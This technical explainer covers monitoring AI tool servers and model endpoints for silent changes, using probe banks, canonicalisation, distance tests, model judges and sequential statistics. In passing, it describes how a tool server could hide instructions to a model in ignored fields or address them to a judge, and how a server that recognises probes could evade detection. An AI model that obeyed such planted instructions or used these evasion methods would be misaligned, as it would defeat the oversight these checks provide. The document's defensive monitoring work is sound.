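The client should also compare the text with the structured data. The specification recommends that the text repeat the structured data as JSON, and when it does, the client can compare the two field by field. Some tools return an ordinary sentence instead, so the client has to find the figures in it before comparing them.

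The client should separately compare `currency` with the currency it requested, because an answer of 95 US dollars fits the schema even though the user asked for euros. This check alone would not catch the 0.95, which is still labelled "EUR".

The table applies these checks to possible answers for 100 dollars, when the correct answer is 95 euros.

| Structured data | Amount in the text | Checks that fail |
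|---|---|---|
| 95 EUR, rate 0.95 | 95 | None |
| "95.00" EUR, rate 0.95 | 95 | Output schema |
| 0.95 EUR, rate 0.95 | 0.95 | Range; amount times rate |
| 95 USD, rate 0.95 | 95 | Units |
| 93 EUR, rate 0.95 | 93 | Amount times rate |
| 95 EUR, rate 0.95 | 93 | Agreement of text and data |
| 93 EUR, rate 0.93 | 93 | None |

The answer in the last row is wrong but passes every check, because an operator who lowers the rate and the amount together produces a plausible and consistent response. The client can catch this only by comparing the response with a figure from elsewhere, such as an earlier response or another supplier of exchange rates.

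### Contract testing

A server's developer can change its output schema at any time. Suppose `convert` starts returning "95.00" as text and the developer edits the schema the same day to allow it. The response would pass validation against the new schema, but a fingerprint of the schema would reveal the edit.

Contract testing avoids this problem by comparing the server with a definition that the user writes and keeps. SmartBear's *MCP plugin* for the testing tool Drift can compare the server's list of tools with the user's definition file without calling any of them, which makes the test safe to run on a live service. It can also call the tools with arguments from the file, validate the results against the output schema and check for particular values.

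By default, the plugin fails the test if a tool is missing, but it only warns about an extra tool or a changed description, and undeclared fields in a result don't cause a failure. The user has to switch on `fail-on-description-change` and `fail-on-undocumented-output` to make the test fail on a rewritten description or an added `note` field. The plugin also cannot log in to a server over the web, so it cannot test remote services that require an account.

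Contracts can cover an agent's requests as well as a server's responses. In *ToolContractGate*, Gupta (2026) built a program that compares each request with a contract the operator has approved. The contract covers the input schema, the tool's name and version, the caller's permissions and the declared side effects. In a test with 35 unsafe and ten safe requests, schema validation alone caught eight of the unsafe requests, while the full contract caught all 35 and blocked none of the safe ones. Schema validation missed, for example, requests that named the wrong tool. Gupta wrote the test cases to exercise these particular checks, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the program would perform on real traffic.

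The program also checks a hash of the approved interface description, but only at startup, and it never compares that description with the running service. Gupta treats a service that changes while its declarations stay the same as a separate problem.

A contract can catch that kind of change if it includes an expected answer, such as 95 euros for the 100-dollar call at the rate of 3 March 2025. A response of 93 would then fail the test, even if the server returned a matching rate of 0.93.

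## Canary inputs and their reference responses

A contract that expects 95 euros for 100 dollars requires somebody to look up the exchange rate, and nobody will do that by hand for hundreds of inputs and dozens of tools. An organisation can instead record what a tool returns while it still trusts the tool, then repeat the same calls later. The client can then check whether the tool still returns 95 without knowing whether 95 is correct. Each chosen call is a canary input, or probe, and the recorded answer is its reference response. The probes and their reference responses together form a probe bank.

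ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues built to check a tool just before an agent uses it, automates the procedure. When an organisation approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 inputs from the tool's input schema, sends them and stores the responses. At each later check, it resends a random sample of the stored inputs and compares the new responses with the original ones. If they differ by more than a set threshold, ProbeID stops the agent from calling the tool.

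### Generating inputs from the schema

ProbeID's generator works through the arguments in the input schema one by one. For a number, it tries boundary values and random ones. If the schema lists the allowed values for an argument, it tries those. It also makes calls with and without the optional arguments.

An argument's type gives little help in choosing canary inputs when the argument is free text. A schema may specify only that `city` is a string, and most random strings will produce the same "not found" error. In a later study of eight servers, Chen and colleagues therefore supplied lists of real values, including 30 city names and 30 time zones, and deliberately made 10% of the draws invalid. For file tools, another 10% of paths pointed outside the permitted folder, which would reveal a server that had stopped enforcing that limit.

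A language model can help generate canary inputs. *Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* (2025) asked a model for test values for an integer field. Given only the type, the model produced a generic mix of negative numbers, zero and positive numbers. When the prompt also included the field's name, `low`, and the name of the structure containing it, `TempRange`, the values looked much more like temperatures.

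Testing with boundary values can reveal a change faster than testing with random ones. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a live tool that adds two numbers, using an altered copy that gave wrong sums for 15% of inputs. A single random probe exposed the copy in 10% of trials, while a single boundary-value probe from ProbeID's generator did so in 60%. But the boundary values happened to fall among the altered inputs more often than average, so the advantage may not carry over to other changes.

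### A small bank for the currency tool

Suppose `convert` also returns the exchange rate it used and the date of that rate, and that it uses the current rate when the optional `date` argument is omitted. A bank written by hand might start with these five entries.

| Canary input | Reference response | What a new answer could mean | Reason for fixing a past date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 USD to EUR, 3 March 2025 | 95 EUR, rate 0.95 | A new source of rates, a fault or skimming | Today's rate moves all day |
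| 0 USD to EUR, 3 March 2025 | 0 EUR, rate 0.95 | A flat fee on every conversion | The amount would stay at 0, but the rate beside it would move |
| 1,000,000 USD to EUR, 3 March 2025 | 950,000 EUR, rate 0.95 | A margin on large sums only | A move of 0.0001 in the rate would shift the answer by 100 euros |
| 100 USD to EUR, 1 March 2025 | 96 EUR, rate 0.96, dated 28 February | A new rule for weekends | 1 March was a Saturday, and today usually isn't |
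| 100 USD to ZZZ, 3 March 2025 | Error: unknown currency | Reworded errors, or instructions hidden in them | With a valid date, the currency is the only mistake in the call |

A generator that tries calls with and without each optional argument will produce some that omit the date. The answers to those calls change during the day, so the client should record the response to every input twice, some hours apart, and discard inputs whose two responses differ.

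An operator who skims only from conversions at today's rate would pass all five probes, and most users want today's rate. The client has to check those conversions in some other way, for example by asking a second supplier at the same moment.

### Canonicalisation and its price

An unchanged tool may still return different values on each call, such as a request number or the time of the call. Canonicalisation removes this harmless variation before the comparison. ProbeID's canonicaliser parses any response that arrives as JSON text, sorts the keys of every object and rounds decimals to six places. It also deletes every field, at any depth, whose name is on a list of twelve that includes `timestamp`, `request_id`, `nonce`, `id` and `date`. It doesn't reorder lists or normalise spaces or accented characters.

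Chen and colleagues added ten random timestamp and identifier fields to each response in a recorded set. The self-distance of an unchanged tool stayed at 0 with the canonicaliser on, but rose to 0.73 out of 1 with it off.

The canonicaliser handles only the field names on its list. When the team gave the extra fields unlisted names, such as a request identifier spelled with a hyphen, self-distance rose to 0.74, as if the canonicaliser were off. The study of eight servers included an echo tool that returned a timestamp under an unlisted name, so none of its responses matched the reference exactly. To allow for this normal variation, an exact comparison had to accept any response, so it also accepted every altered version.

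Deleting a field also hides any drift in it. The weekend entry for `convert` returns the date 28 February, which shows the user that the figure is Friday's. If the tool started labelling the same figure 1 March, or left the date out, ProbeID would detect no difference, because `date` is on its list of fields to delete.

Such losses appeared in the team's own benchmark, where ProbeID had to pick out the original tool from among four altered copies. On responses without added noise, it succeeded in 95.2% of cases with the canonicaliser on and 97.4% with it off. In the cases that accounted for this gap, the canonicaliser had made 40 altered copies look identical to the original. Of these, 34 lacked a date, cursor or id field, and the other six had wrong values only in such fields.

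An attacker who knew which fields the comparison ignores could put instructions to the model in one of them, such as `id`, because the model reads the whole response. A separate list of ignored fields for each tool is safer than a general one. It is also safer to replace a variable value with a placeholder than to delete the field, because a missing field then still counts as a change. The client can check separately that the `id` looks like an identifier. For `convert`, the date should stay in the comparison, since a call about a fixed past day should always return the same date.

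### How many probes it takes to reach a change

A changed tool gives itself away only if a probe uses an input that the change affects. Let f be the fraction of inputs affected. One random probe misses with probability 1 − f, and m independent probes all miss with probability (1 − f)^m. The chance that at least one hits is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^m.

By the same arithmetic, if each probe has a small chance f of reaching the new version during a staged rollout, about 3/f probes give a 95% chance of reaching it at least once.

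| Inputs affected | Chance that 20 probes hit the change | Probes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 15% | 96% | 19 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Chen and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with results from two real programs that turn data into JSON text, one from Python and one from the JavaScript engine V8. The programs produce the same text for most inputs, but Python's writes 62.0 where V8's writes 62, and they write accented letters differently. When about 15% of probes contained a value that the programs write differently, one probe distinguished them in 15% of trials and 16 probes did so in 93%, matching the formula's predictions.

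In practice, f refers to the inputs the generator produces, which may not resemble what users send. A change that affects a tenth of real requests may therefore affect none of the probes. Replaying the same bank every night does not improve the odds of detection, because entries that miss the change once will miss it every time.

Using knowledge of the tool to choose canary inputs can improve detection more than adding random probes. Suppose `convert` handles 30 currencies and its operator starts skimming from conversions that involve yen. This affects 58 of the 870 ordered currency pairs, or 6.7%. Five random probes have a 29% chance of including an affected pair, and a 95% chance requires 44 probes. Converting dollars to each of the other currencies takes 29 probes and is certain to include yen.

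### Two tools that no probe reached

For some changes, f is zero. In the agent experiment, Chen and colleagues swapped servers for altered copies, and ten of the altered tools gave the agent wrong values. The probe banks detected eight of them. The other two passed every check, even when ProbeID replayed the whole bank.

One of the two tools calculates the determinant of a matrix that an earlier call has stored under a name. ProbeID's generator made up names that had not been stored, so the original and the altered copy both returned a message that the matrix did not exist. The other tool, `convert_batch`, takes a list of unit conversions, each with its own fields. The generator could produce only seven distinct probes from this nested schema, and none included a kind of conversion that the change affected.

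With ProbeID in place, the number of calls that gave the agent a wrong value fell from 93 to 20, and the number of affected tasks fell from 15 of the 16 to 9. Each of these two tools received 10 of the remaining 20 calls.

More probes from the same generator would not have helped. The determinant tool needs a probe with two calls, one to store a known matrix and one to request its determinant. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) describes PETIT, a testing program for web services that keeps the data it generates in a pool and reuses it when a later test needs the same type. A probe generator could keep the names of stored matrices in the same way. For `convert_batch`, a developer could combine single conversions from the other tools' banks into a list.

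Both gaps were visible before the attack. After recording a bank of canary inputs, an organisation should count the distinct inputs and the responses that aren't errors. A bank with only seven distinct inputs, or with hundreds of identical "does not exist" messages, probably tests very little.

### Side effects, state and rate limits

Each canary input is a real call to the tool, so testing an email tool sends an email. Chen and colleagues therefore limited their census to read-only tools. For tools that write data, they ran tests only in sandboxes, isolated copies that they could reset.

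Resetting matters because many tools keep state between calls. One test used a counter that adds 1 at each call and returns the running total, along with an altered version that adds 2. When all the probes went to one running instance, the total had changed between the recording and the check, so even the unaltered counter failed to match its own reference. With a fresh instance for each set of probes, ProbeID identified the original in all 30 trials. Sandboxes also allow probes that write data. Probes that wrote a value, changed it and read it back detected an altered data store that silently ignored overwrites.

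Users can start a fresh copy of a local server, but they cannot reset a remote one, so they need a test account or a dry-run mode from the operator. Without either, it is better to accept that the bank will not cover tools that write data.

The number of calls can also be a problem. In one run of the agent experiment, ProbeID made 135,111 probe calls while the agent made 1,417 calls, or about 95 probes per agent call. This may be acceptable for a local server, since 512 probes took 0.66 seconds in the study of eight servers, but 96 probes of a tool that relied on a public weather service took about 4.2 minutes. Remote operators may also charge for each call or block clients that send too many. A client can stay within the limits by sending a small random subset of the probes at each check, but it will then take longer on average to find a change that affects few inputs.

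### References from a compromised server

If an attacker controlled the server when the organisation recorded the bank, the bank contains the attacker's responses. ProbeID will accept those responses for as long as they stay the same, and will report drift when somebody repairs the server.

Spot checks reduce this risk. A reviewer can compare the entry for 3 March with the rate a central bank published for that day. If the server's code is public, the organisation can review it, build its own copy, record the reference responses from that copy and use them to check the operator's remote server.

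The same risk returns with every update. Somebody has to record new references after a legitimate change, but a client that did this automatically after each alarm would also record malicious behaviour as the reference. A person should read the old and new responses before replacing any reference.

### Keeping the probes secret

A server that can recognise probes can answer them as before while changing its answers to other requests. ProbeID therefore chooses the inputs for each check in secret.

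Chen and colleagues tested how much it helps to keep probes secret, using an altered adding tool that still gave correct sums on a chosen share of inputs. When that share was half, ProbeID identified the original tool in all 160 trials with eight secret probes. When it was 90%, ProbeID did so in 84% of trials with 16 probes. If the altered tool had the probes in advance, ProbeID never distinguished it from the original, however many probes it sent.

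Canary inputs become less secret with use, because the server receives every probe and can log it. In the agent experiment, ProbeID sent the whole bank at every check, so an attacker who logged the probes could have learned all of it. Recording a larger bank and holding part of it back delays this but doesn't prevent it. Planned sets have a similar weakness, since an attacker could easily guess that a monitor will convert dollars to each currency in turn.

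### When a language model answers

Some tools pass the request to a language model, for example to summarise a page, so their canary inputs are prompts. Most research on canary prompts concerns model endpoints, the services through which developers call a model directly, but much the same questions apply to these tools.

An early example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

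In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version usually tested for divisors. The model's default guess had changed, which looked like a lost ability because "yes" was always the correct answer in the original test.

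The probes had still detected a real change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found that the June version put extra marks around the code it wrote, and that the share of its answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor did not accept this as lost ability either, but they agreed that such shifts can break software built on a model. A monitor should therefore report that an answer has changed and leave quality to a separate test. It should also include questions with different correct answers, so that a new default answer is easy to recognise.

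Very easy questions make weak canaries because a correct answer does little to identify the model that gave it, though a wrong answer would be alarming. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes using ten such questions, including "What is 2+2?", with four recorded answers to each, to search for models with hidden harmful behaviour.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises. When the researchers recorded one model's answers about common facts, other models gave the same answers 78% to 96% of the time. For facts at the edge of the first model's knowledge, the others agreed only 44% to 79% of the time, while the first model repeated its own answers 84% to 93% of the time. Some of those answers are wrong, but they still help identify the model, because a model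 that always gives the same wrong height for an obscure mountain is easy to tell from one that gives another height.

KBF finds such questions by having the model propose facts, asking about each one again under different settings and keeping those with a consistent answer. In tests on 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, with no false alarms in 16 controls. A reseller who recognised a fixed set of questions could forward only those to the genuine model, so KBF can also generate new ones that look like ordinary requests.

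An unchanged model may give different answers to the same prompt. Most services pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that the underlying probabilities also fluctuate because a service processes requests in batches and on varying hardware. A reference for a language model therefore has to be a collection of responses.

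*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which collects 800 short responses to a fixed set of prompts, typically every few hours. In controlled tests, one round was enough to detect a new model, a new version or a switch to storing numbers less precisely. It took 18 rounds to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The model had not changed, so such a monitor detects changes in the service as a whole.

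Other methods need far fewer calls. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for over four months, recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words, and found 37 suspected changes. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, the method needs these probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, return them.

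Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes in a model using prompts for which its top answers are nearly tied. To find these prompts, they send each candidate three times at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. A tiny change in the model is then enough to make one of the answers disappear. With five prompts and three samples of each per day, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one model to a different one. For an ordinary tool, canary inputs should instead be ones whose answer never varies.

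A tool server may not let its users set the temperature or see probabilities, and it may add its own instructions to every prompt. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), even honest model providers vary temperature, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting it. Such settings shift all the responses together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that remain unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. An auditor has to score each response with the advertised model to tell the two apart, but users of a tool often don't know which model that is. Short factual prompts with stored answers are more practical for them.

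## Deciding whether a response has changed

Replaying a probe bank gives the client two responses to each input, one from the day of approval and one from today. If `convert` has always returned 95 for a certain call, a 93 is clearly a change. But a weather service or a language model rarely returns the same answer twice, so the client has to measure how far apart two responses are and decide how much difference is normal.

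### Exact equality and structural distance

Exact equality is the simplest comparison. After canonicalisation, it scores a pair of responses 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ. The average score over many probes is the share of responses that changed.

A structural distance gives partial credit for the parts that still agree. Chen and colleagues built one into ProbeID that compares two responses field by field. Single values, such as numbers or text, score 0 if they are equal and 1 if not. The distance between two objects is the average score over every field that appears in either, and a field that appears in only one scores 1. Lists work the same way, position by position, so the distance always lies between 0 and 1.

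Suppose the reference response for 100 dollars is `{"amount": 95, "currency": "EUR", "rate": 0.95, "date": "2025-03-03"}`, and today the tool returns an amount of 93 and a rate of 0.93 with the other two fields unchanged. Exact equality gives a distance of 1, while the structural distance is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

The table scores some other possible responses against the same reference.

| New response | Exact equality | Structural distance |
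|---|---|---|
| Same fields in a different order | 0 | 0 |
| Amount 93, rate 0.93 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Amount 93, rate still 0.95 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Amount 95.01 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Amount "95.00" as text | 1 | 0.25 |
| An extra field, `note`, with instructions to the model | 1 | 0.2 |
| An error instead of a result | 1 | 1 |

The error scores 1 because ProbeID also compares whether each call succeeded, and a difference there overrides any agreement elsewhere.

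The two scores can help the client separate changes from noise, but neither measures harm. An error of one cent and an error of two euros get the same structural distance, and the hidden instructions get the lowest score of all the changed responses. Somebody therefore has to read the responses to find out how serious a change is.

Partial credit also makes small changes in large responses hard to see. Chen and colleagues requested records from a memory server and altered one record in each response. The distance was 0.083 when the response held a single record and 0.002 when it held 40, whereas a test for exact equality would score both responses 1.

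### Maximum mean discrepancy and model judges

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets of responses instead of individual pairs. It needs a similarity score for any two responses, such as how many four-character sequences they share. For a reference set A and a new set B,

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

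If the tool has not changed, a response in A resembles those in B about as much as it resembles the others in A, and the MMD is close to zero. If the tool has changed, the two sets become less similar and the MMD rises. This suits tools whose answers vary at random, because individual responses to the same input do not have to match. But MMD does not track which input produced which response. If a tool swapped its answers to two inputs, both sets would contain the same responses and MMD would not detect the change.

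The fourth option is a judge, a language model that reads the old and new responses and gives a verdict. The judge in *MCPShield* must rate drift from 1 to 5, give a reason, and choose signals from a fixed list that includes shifted output, a spike in errors and a new network domain. The fixed list makes its verdicts comparable between runs. A judge can distinguish a reworded error message from a wrong sum of money, which the numerical scores cannot. However, a malicious server could put instructions to the judge in its responses.

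### Self-distance

The client can estimate a tool's self-distance at approval by sending every probe twice and averaging the distances between the paired responses.

The alarm threshold has to be higher than the tool's self-distance, or the alarm would go off when nothing had changed. In the eleven-week census, an air-quality tool had a self-distance of 0.07. A day later, its responses were 0.25 away from the recorded ones. Only the excess of 0.18 is evidence of a change. The threshold also has to allow for chance, because a small sample of probes can give an unusually high average distance.

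Self-distance depends on how responses are compared as well as on the tool. In the study of eight servers, the echo tool's timestamp made exact equality fail, but the tool's self-distance was only 0.25 under the structural distance because the rest of the response matched. With that distance, ProbeID could detect altered versions that changed the other fields.

Some tools are too noisy for either comparison. One weather tool in the same study had a self-distance of about 0.91. ProbeID had 96 probes for it and added an allowance of 0.14, which put the threshold at 1.05, above the largest possible distance. The tool passed even after Chen and colleagues altered all of its answers. A monitor should calculate its thresholds in advance and list the tools that can never trigger an alarm, because a pass from one of them is no evidence that the tool is unchanged.

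### ProbeID's decision rule

Chen and colleagues designed ProbeID for an agent that must choose among several servers with the same description, some of which may be impostors. ProbeID sends the same secret probes to every candidate and calculates each candidate's average distance from the reference. It picks the nearest candidate if that candidate passes two gates.

The distance gate rejects the nearest candidate if it is too far from the reference, which suggests that none of the candidates is the original. The gap gate rejects it if the runner-up is almost as close, since either could then be the original. If either gate rejects the candidate, ProbeID abstains.

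Several of the experiments used a maximum distance of 0.5 and a minimum gap of 0.05. With these settings, ProbeID would accept the nearer of two candidates at distances 0.02 and 0.40. It would abstain at 0.62 and 0.80 because both candidates are too far away. It would also abstain at 0.02 and 0.03 because the gap between them is too small. When ProbeID abstains, the agent can ask for confirmation or go back to choosing by description, though ProbeID's error guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

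A monitor usually has one server under one trusted name, so there is no runner-up and only the distance gate applies. Abstaining then means refusing the server. ProbeID sets the maximum distance to the self-distance plus an allowance that shrinks with more probes. For a 5% error probability, the allowance is 0.06 with 512 probes, 0.51 with seven, and 1.36 with one, which is too large for the gate to refuse anything.

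Chen and colleagues later applied the gate to their census, using exact equality and at most 32 probes per tool. The gate refused only three of the seven tools that had drifted. Of the four it accepted, three had only one recorded probe each and the fourth was too noisy.

### How many probes the rule needs

Let g be the margin, the smallest amount by which a wrong candidate's true average distance exceeds the original's. Let N be the number of candidates and d the error probability that the client will tolerate. ProbeID's nearest candidate is the right one with probability at least 1 − d if the number of probes m satisfies

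m > (2/g²) · ln(2N/d).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality: for m independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample average differs from the true average by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). By the union bound, the chance that this happens for at least one of N candidates is at most the sum of their separate chances, and so at most 2Ne^(−2mε²).

If every average is off by less than g/2, the original's measured distance falls below the midpoint between its true distance and the closest impostor's, and every impostor's measured distance falls above that midpoint. The original therefore has the smallest measured distance. Setting ε to g/2, requiring the total chance of failure to be less than d, and solving for m gives the formula.

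With ten candidates and an error probability of 0.05, ln(2N/d) is ln 400, or 5.99. A margin of 0.2 requires 50 × 5.99, which rounds up to 300 probes. A margin of 0.5 requires 8 × 5.99, which rounds up to 48. The number of candidates affects the requirement far less than the margin does. At a margin of 0.2, going from ten candidates to 1,000 raises the requirement only from 300 probes to 530.

The guarantee has several conditions:

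- The original must be among the candidates.
- The client must draw the probes at random. A random subset of a stored bank qualifies, but the margin then describes the bank and not the inputs that users send.
- The result of one probe must not affect another, which excludes tools that keep state between calls.
- The score must be an average of per-probe distances between 0 and 1. Exact equality and the structural distance both qualify, but MMD does not.

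The formula gives the number of probes ProbeID needs to pick the nearest candidate. To guarantee that the original also passes the gates, ProbeID needs four times as many, or 192 instead of 48 in the example with a margin of 0.5. With fewer probes, it may abstain.

The limit d applies to the error rate over all checks, including those where ProbeID abstains. If ProbeID decides in only 15% of checks, up to a third of those decisions could be wrong without exceeding a 5% limit (0.05 / 0.15 ≈ 0.33).

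For tools with little noise, the formula gives far more probes than necessary because most of them serve to average out noise. For the operator who skims only from yen conversions, the margin under exact equality is 0.067, and the formula requires about 1,660 probes even for a single server. But one mismatch proves a change in a tool as steady as `convert`, so 44 random probes are usually enough.

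Chen and colleagues also derive a version of the formula that accounts for how much the distances vary between probes. If the standard deviation of the distances is at most 0.1, a margin of 0.2 with ten candidates requires 52 probes instead of 300.

### Results on recorded and live tools

The main benchmark uses recorded responses from real web services. Chen and colleagues gave ProbeID an original tool and up to eight copies that had the same description but returned wrong values or left out a field. With eight copies and at most 12 probes per tool, ProbeID picked the original in 95.6% of 450 cases. Three methods that matched descriptions did so in 11%, the same as guessing among nine candidates. In every case that ProbeID missed, a copy's responses were identical to the original's after canonicalisation.

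These altered copies were easy to recognise. In a similar test with four copies, a program that used only the type and length of each response picked the original 92.7% of the time. The 95.6% was also measured with ProbeID forced to choose. With the gates set to thresholds from the theory, ProbeID made no wrong decisions but decided only 69 of the 450 cases, because 12 probes are too few to satisfy the gap gate unless the copies are very different.

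In a harder test, Chen and colleagues checked whether ProbeID rejects a replacement when the original is gone. They used the banks from their agent trial, which included eight altered tools whose changes the probes could reach. For each tool, they drew 1,000 random sets of probes and counted how often the distance gate accepted the replacement.

| Probes | Accepted under exact equality | Accepted under structural distance |
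|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4% | 80.7% |
| 32 | 0.6% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 0% | 55.2% |
| 128 | 0% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% |

No unchanged tool was refused under either exact equality or the structural distance. Exact equality needed far fewer probes because these tools were deterministic and most returned several fields, only one of which changed in the altered versions. For a density converter, for example, the margin was 0.88 under equality and 0.18 under the structural distance. The required number of probes varies inversely with the square of the margin, so a margin five times as large needs about a twenty-fifth as many probes.

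The researchers already knew the outcome of the experiment that produced those banks, so they fixed their rules and seven kinds of replacement before testing them on 38 read-only tools from eight servers. Among the 22 local tools with enough distinct inputs, the structural distance caught every replacement that changed all answers. When a replacement changed the answers to only one input in twenty, it went undetected in 14 of the 22 tools, even with all 512 probes. The margins for those 14 were between 0.004 and 0.053, below the allowance of 0.06.

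That allowance covers the risk of an unlucky sample, which doesn't exist when a client sends the entire bank. Chen and colleagues later added a gate whose allowance falls to zero as the sample approaches the whole bank, and it refused all 14. It also refused every legitimate update that changed an answer, including the new field the researchers added to each of seven local tools. This is probably the right trade-off for ordinary deterministic tools, since a person can approve a new field in a minute. It is riskier for noisy tools, because the gate refuses an unchanged tool if its distance is even slightly above the self-distance measured at approval.

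### Which comparison suits which noise

To compare the methods under noise, Chen and colleagues kept the altered copies the same and disturbed the responses, either by adding ten random fields that the canonicaliser did not recognise or by changing each value with a probability of 10% or 20%. The table gives the share of cases in which each method picked the original from among four altered copies.

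| Comparison | No noise | Unrecognised fields | 10% of values changed | 20% of values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | 95.2% | 8.3% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Structural distance | 95.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| MMD | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 94.9% |

Without noise, the three methods are equally accurate, and exact equality is the best choice because it needs the fewest probes to refuse a replacement. Exact equality fails completely if every response contains a new timestamp or request number that the client has not removed. The structural distance still works with such fields because the rest of the response matches.

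MMD does best when the values themselves fluctuate. With eight copies and 20% of values changed, it picked the original in 94.4% of cases, compared with 88.1% for the structural distance. With 10% changed, the difference was too small to be reliable.

A test that tolerates noise can still miss small changes. In their study of next-word probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five language models, many only slightly different from the originals. They scored each detection method by the chance that it would rate an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. An MMD test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin had devised for auditing model providers scored 0.67, while comparing next-word probabilities scored 0.92 at about a thousandth of the cost.

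### How well a model judge does

Chen and colleagues also gave two language models the responses to the same probes and asked which candidate matched the reference. The smaller, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 97.3% of the time with one altered copy but 84.4% with eight. With eight altered copies, Qwen2.5-32B was right 95.0% of the time, against 95.2% for the structural distance. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are a lower limit on what a judge can do.

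The larger judge took 3.4 seconds per decision on a dedicated graphics processor, while computing the structural distance took 3.5 milliseconds on one processor core. These times exclude the probe calls, which often take longer than the decision when a tool depends on a slow remote service.

Long responses were a bigger problem for the judge than speed. The researchers had cut each response to 200 characters. When they supplied complete responses, between 8% and 17% of the prompts no longer fitted into the model's context. Accuracy stayed about the same for the prompts that did fit. When the researchers repeated 900 decisions three times, the judge made the same choice each time.

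A judge that only matches responses therefore adds cost without adding accuracy. A judge is more useful for deciding whether a difference found by numerical comparison matters, but this experiment did not test that ability.

### Why daily checks accumulate false alarms

A threshold that rarely causes a false alarm on a single check may still cause many over a year. Suppose an unchanged tool has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm at each daily check, and the checks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Over a year, the client should expect about 18 false alarms.

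This problem affects noisy tools, especially those in which a language model writes the answer. Tools that always give the same answer don't have it, because their distance stays at exactly zero until something changes.

The crudest solution is to set a very high threshold. In their hourly checks of model endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This keeps false alarms rare but will miss small changes. The researchers could not check their detections because none of the providers they contacted would confirm or explain a change.

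Another solution is to wait and see whether a change lasts. In their later study of 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the responses had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. A random fluctuation rarely lasts that long. This rule delays any alarm by four days, and it would miss a tool that misbehaved for only one night.

### Sequential tests

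A sequential test evaluates evidence as it arrives and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Its thresholds account for this repeated checking, which would otherwise cause extra false alarms.

Within a single check, a sequential version of ProbeID tests the average distance after 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 512 probes, and divides the 5% error probability equally among these seven tests. On the 22 local tools, it needed eight probes on average to refuse replacements that changed every answer, and 128 to accept unchanged tools, a quarter of what the fixed version needs. If the evidence is still unclear after the last probe, it reports the check as inconclusive.

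Dividing the error probability across checks works for seven checks but not for a monitor that runs indefinitely, because each day's share would shrink towards zero. Stability Monitor, from Leshin and colleagues, instead accumulates evidence from one check to the next.

At each check, the program converts the model's responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then calculates the energy distance, a close relative of MMD, between the new set and a baseline set. To test whether this distance is unusual, the program pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and measures the distance between the halves each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means an unchanged endpoint would rarely produce such a large distance, so the test automatically accounts for self-distance.

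The program then turns the sequence of p-values into e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. One standard conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.04 into 2.5 and a p-value of 0.5 into 0.7. If each p-value is valid regardless of the earlier ones, the client can multiply the e-values, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 on an unchanged tool is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Four p-values of 0.04 in a row give 2.5⁴, or about 39, which is enough for an alarm even though none would be convincing alone. Stability Monitor could eventually detect even a small change in temperature this way.

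Stability Monitor compares every new set with the same baseline, so the results are not fully independent, and an unusual baseline would distort all of them in the same direction. This may have affected the results in November 2025, when the program reported a change at nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 hosted by DeepInfra, and none at the endpoint of Moonshot, which made the model. DeepInfra may have changed its service constantly, or it may have sent requests to a mixture of machines that gave slightly different answers. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such mixtures make it harder to distinguish a change from permanent instability. Collecting the baseline over several days would help because it would include more of the normal variation.

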